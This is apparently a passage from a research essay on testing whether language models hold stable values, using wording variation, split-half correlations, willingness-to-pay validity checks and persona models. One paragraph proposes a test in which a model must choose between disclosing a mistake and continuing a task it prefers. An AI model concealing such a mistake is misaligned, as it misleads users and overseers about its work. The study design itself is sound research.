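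These figures are reliable only if the wordings are well chosen. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all wordings to measure the same thing. Reviewers who haven't seen the results should remove any wording that gives a moral reason to answer differently.

The study should use more of its model calls to vary the wording than to repeat the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times with randomness switched off, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. They also cite an analysis in which increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. But a few repeats with normal randomness are necessary, because models differ greatly in how consistently they answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement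 in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered a question about vaccine safety ten times on behalf of each of 340 people. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.98.

Researchers should correlate the halves across questions for each model separately. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) shows the problem with correlating across models instead. When models saw the same item twice with an identical prompt, their answers matched only 70.5% of the time. Yet their average scores on 35 items shared by two questionnaires correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. Stable traits could explain this correlation, but so could a tendency of some models to always agree more than others. Within one model, a tendency to say "yes" raises the scores on all questions, so it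 doesn't create a correlation between the halves.

The different formats also allow what psychologists call a multitrait-multimethod comparison, which Contreras used on questionnaires for models. Two measures of honesty in different formats should agree more closely than measures of honesty and loyalty in the same format. If they don't, the format may be determining the scores. Existing results are mixed. When Chetvergov and colleagues ranked ten values for each model, the rankings from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with those from choices, but only 0.43 with those from free text. Poor agreement does not prove that the value is missing, since one format may measure it poorly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that questionnaires often fail to reproduce the expected relations between values in models, while one method based on free text largely succeeded.

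The researchers should set aside 40 of the 100 questions until they have estimated the model's preferences from the rest. Those 40 should describe new situations, not variations on famous dilemmas, so that the model cannot rely on an answer it learned in training.

Researchers also need a task in which the model must give up something it would otherwise choose in order to be honest. For example, a model could be partway through a task that its earlier choices show it prefers, and discover a mistake. Telling the user about the mistake would end the task. A test of effort would be less suitable, because a model may work equally hard whatever the reward. If the model is open-weight, researchers can also check whether its internal evaluation of the options changes when the wording does.

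The table gives the results each account predicts. The column for the measurement account assumes that the model has stable values which ordinary questions miss. The account is also consistent with the model having no stable values, in which case better questions would reveal no pattern.

| Test | Measurement account | Hidden-preference account | Persona account | No-values account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
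| Repeat one wording in new conversations | Few flips | Flips on close questions | Flips on many questions together, if chance affects the persona | Few flips if the prompt settles the answer |
| Average over opposite orders, labels and keying | Most of the instability disappears | Random flips remain | Differences between personas remain | Effects of other wording remain |
| Compare related questions within and across conversations | Same agreement | Same agreement | More agreement within conversations | Same agreement, apart from copying earlier answers |
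| Predict half of the wordings from the other half | Works once biases cancel | Works except on the closest questions | Works if the mix of personas is steady | Works only where most learned reasons favour one side |
| Predict new cases | Works in a better format | Works from averaged answers | Works for each persona separately | Fails on contested questions |
| Observe a task with consequences | Conduct is consistent | Conduct matches averaged answers | Conduct matches the same persona's answers | Conduct depends on how the task is described |
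| Read the internal evaluation when the answer flips | Stays the same | Varies around a fixed average | Changes along with the persona | Changes without a change of persona |

### Testing validity without a true value

The study cannot compare the model's answers with its true values, because nobody knows what they are. Economists have the same difficulty when they ask how much people would pay for cleaner rivers, because cleaner rivers have no market price. Instead, they check whether the answers respond to what should matter. If someone would pay $100 to clean one lake, they should be willing to pay at least as much to clean that lake and another one.

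In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Daniel Alexander and Catherine Kling applied this method to six models, using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would require it to pay a yearly tax for five years. The researchers varied the clean-up, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000, and collected 16,200 votes.

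The simplest prediction is that support falls as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted "yes" 87% of the time at that price. Of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 8%.

Haiku's votes would have a flip rate of zero, but they don't measure how much it values clean water. Schwager and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a very small Llama model, which hardly reacted to some prompt changes because it failed to process them. A study of values therefore has to test sensitivity as well as stability.

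Another prediction is that cleaning a large region is worth at least as much as cleaning the local area inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the local area in five of eight. The models did better on income. Their estimated willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, though many of these were easy to pass because the tax went no higher than $3,000.

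Alexander and Kling also compared question formats. When they asked for the highest tax a household should accept, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, even though it had voted for a $3,000 tax on a household with a lower income. The measurement account would predict this inconsistency. A bias towards "yes" could have produced the flat results, and the researchers had not yet swapped the order of the two answers to check.

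Researchers could test honesty by varying how much harm a lie does. A model that values honesty because lies hurt people should be at least as unwilling to tell a lie that costs someone $10,000 as one that costs $10. It should also be more willing to stay silent if the other person already knows the truth. Researchers should record these predictions before collecting data, as Alexander and Kling did for some of theirs.

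These tests can reveal a bad measure, but they are less useful for choosing between the other accounts. Suppose that in half of its conversations a model plays a character who would accept a tax of up to $500 for clean water, and in the rest it plays one who would accept up to $2,000. Support is 100% up to $500, 50% between $500 and $2,000, and zero above that. The model passes the price test without having a single view of what clean water is worth. A model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.

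The survey is also limited as a test of values because the models answered as advisers and never paid anything. Alexander and Kling chose the adviser role so that an inconsistent answer would be a mistake rather than a matter of taste. But good advice to a household reflects the household's interests, so it may reveal little about what the model itself favours.

### Accounts that can hold together

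A real model may combine traits of several of the imaginary respondents. The measurement account can be true alongside any of the others, because a response bias can distort any model's answers.

The persona and hidden-preference accounts can also both be true, since each character may have stable preferences but express them with some noise. Suppose a model flips 32% of the time across conversations but only 18% within one, and that its answers come from two characters with opposite preferences and the same error rate, e. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate of 10%. The more common character must then appear in 87.5% of conversations, so that the model gives its more common answer 80% of the time (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8) and flips 32% of the time across conversations (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Researchers can therefore estimate how much each process contributes if they have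 ruled out the model simply repeating itself.

The no-values and hidden-preference accounts conflict only when both are about the same question and the same possible holder of values, such as the Assistant or the whole network.

### Personas and answers built by context

The two accounts that are hardest to separate are the no-values account and the version of the persona account in which the wording selects the persona. Suppose 80% of wordings always bring out one character and 20% always bring out another who disagrees with the first about everything. Repeating a wording never changes the answer, two randomly chosen wordings disagree 32% of the time, and the correlation between halves is 0.97. If each new wording selects the character again, putting two wordings in one conversation makes no difference. A model without characters would produce all the same results if it built each answer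 from the reasons that the prompt brings up, and 80% of wordings brought up reasons for the same side.

Researchers could then check whether the same wordings reverse the answers to many questions at once, as a change of character should. But a formal wording might lead the model to consider reasons about rules on every question, which would also reverse many answers at once.

An unrestricted persona account can fit any results, because it can assign a different persona to every context. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this by counting a character as a persona only if it has a stable profile that researchers can recognise when it reappears. A persona account with two such characters makes definite predictions. Suppose the first character says "yes" to question A 90% of the time and to question B 10% of the time, while the second says "yes" to A 10% of the time and to B 50% of the time. If a new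 context produces 70% "yes" answers to A, the characters' weights must be 75% and 25%. The model should then say "yes" to B 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 20%, of the time.

If the model said "yes" 60% of the time, these two characters could not explain its answers. But a correct prediction would not prove that the characters exist, because a model without them would give the same answers if contexts made it stricter or more lenient along a single scale. Economic theories of choice have similar limits. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that different mixtures of preferences can generally produce identical choice frequencies, although certain assumptions about the preferences make the mixture identifiable.

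Internal evidence might help where behaviour cannot, because researchers can check whether a model's traits shift along with its evaluation. If its activations kept returning to the same few combinations of traits across many contexts, that would support the account based on recurring characters. But the two accounts may partly describe the same process. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* suggests that personas share some of the mechanisms for evaluating options. If so, a persona might be part of the context from which a model builds its evaluation, and the model could build the same evaluation whenever that persona returns.
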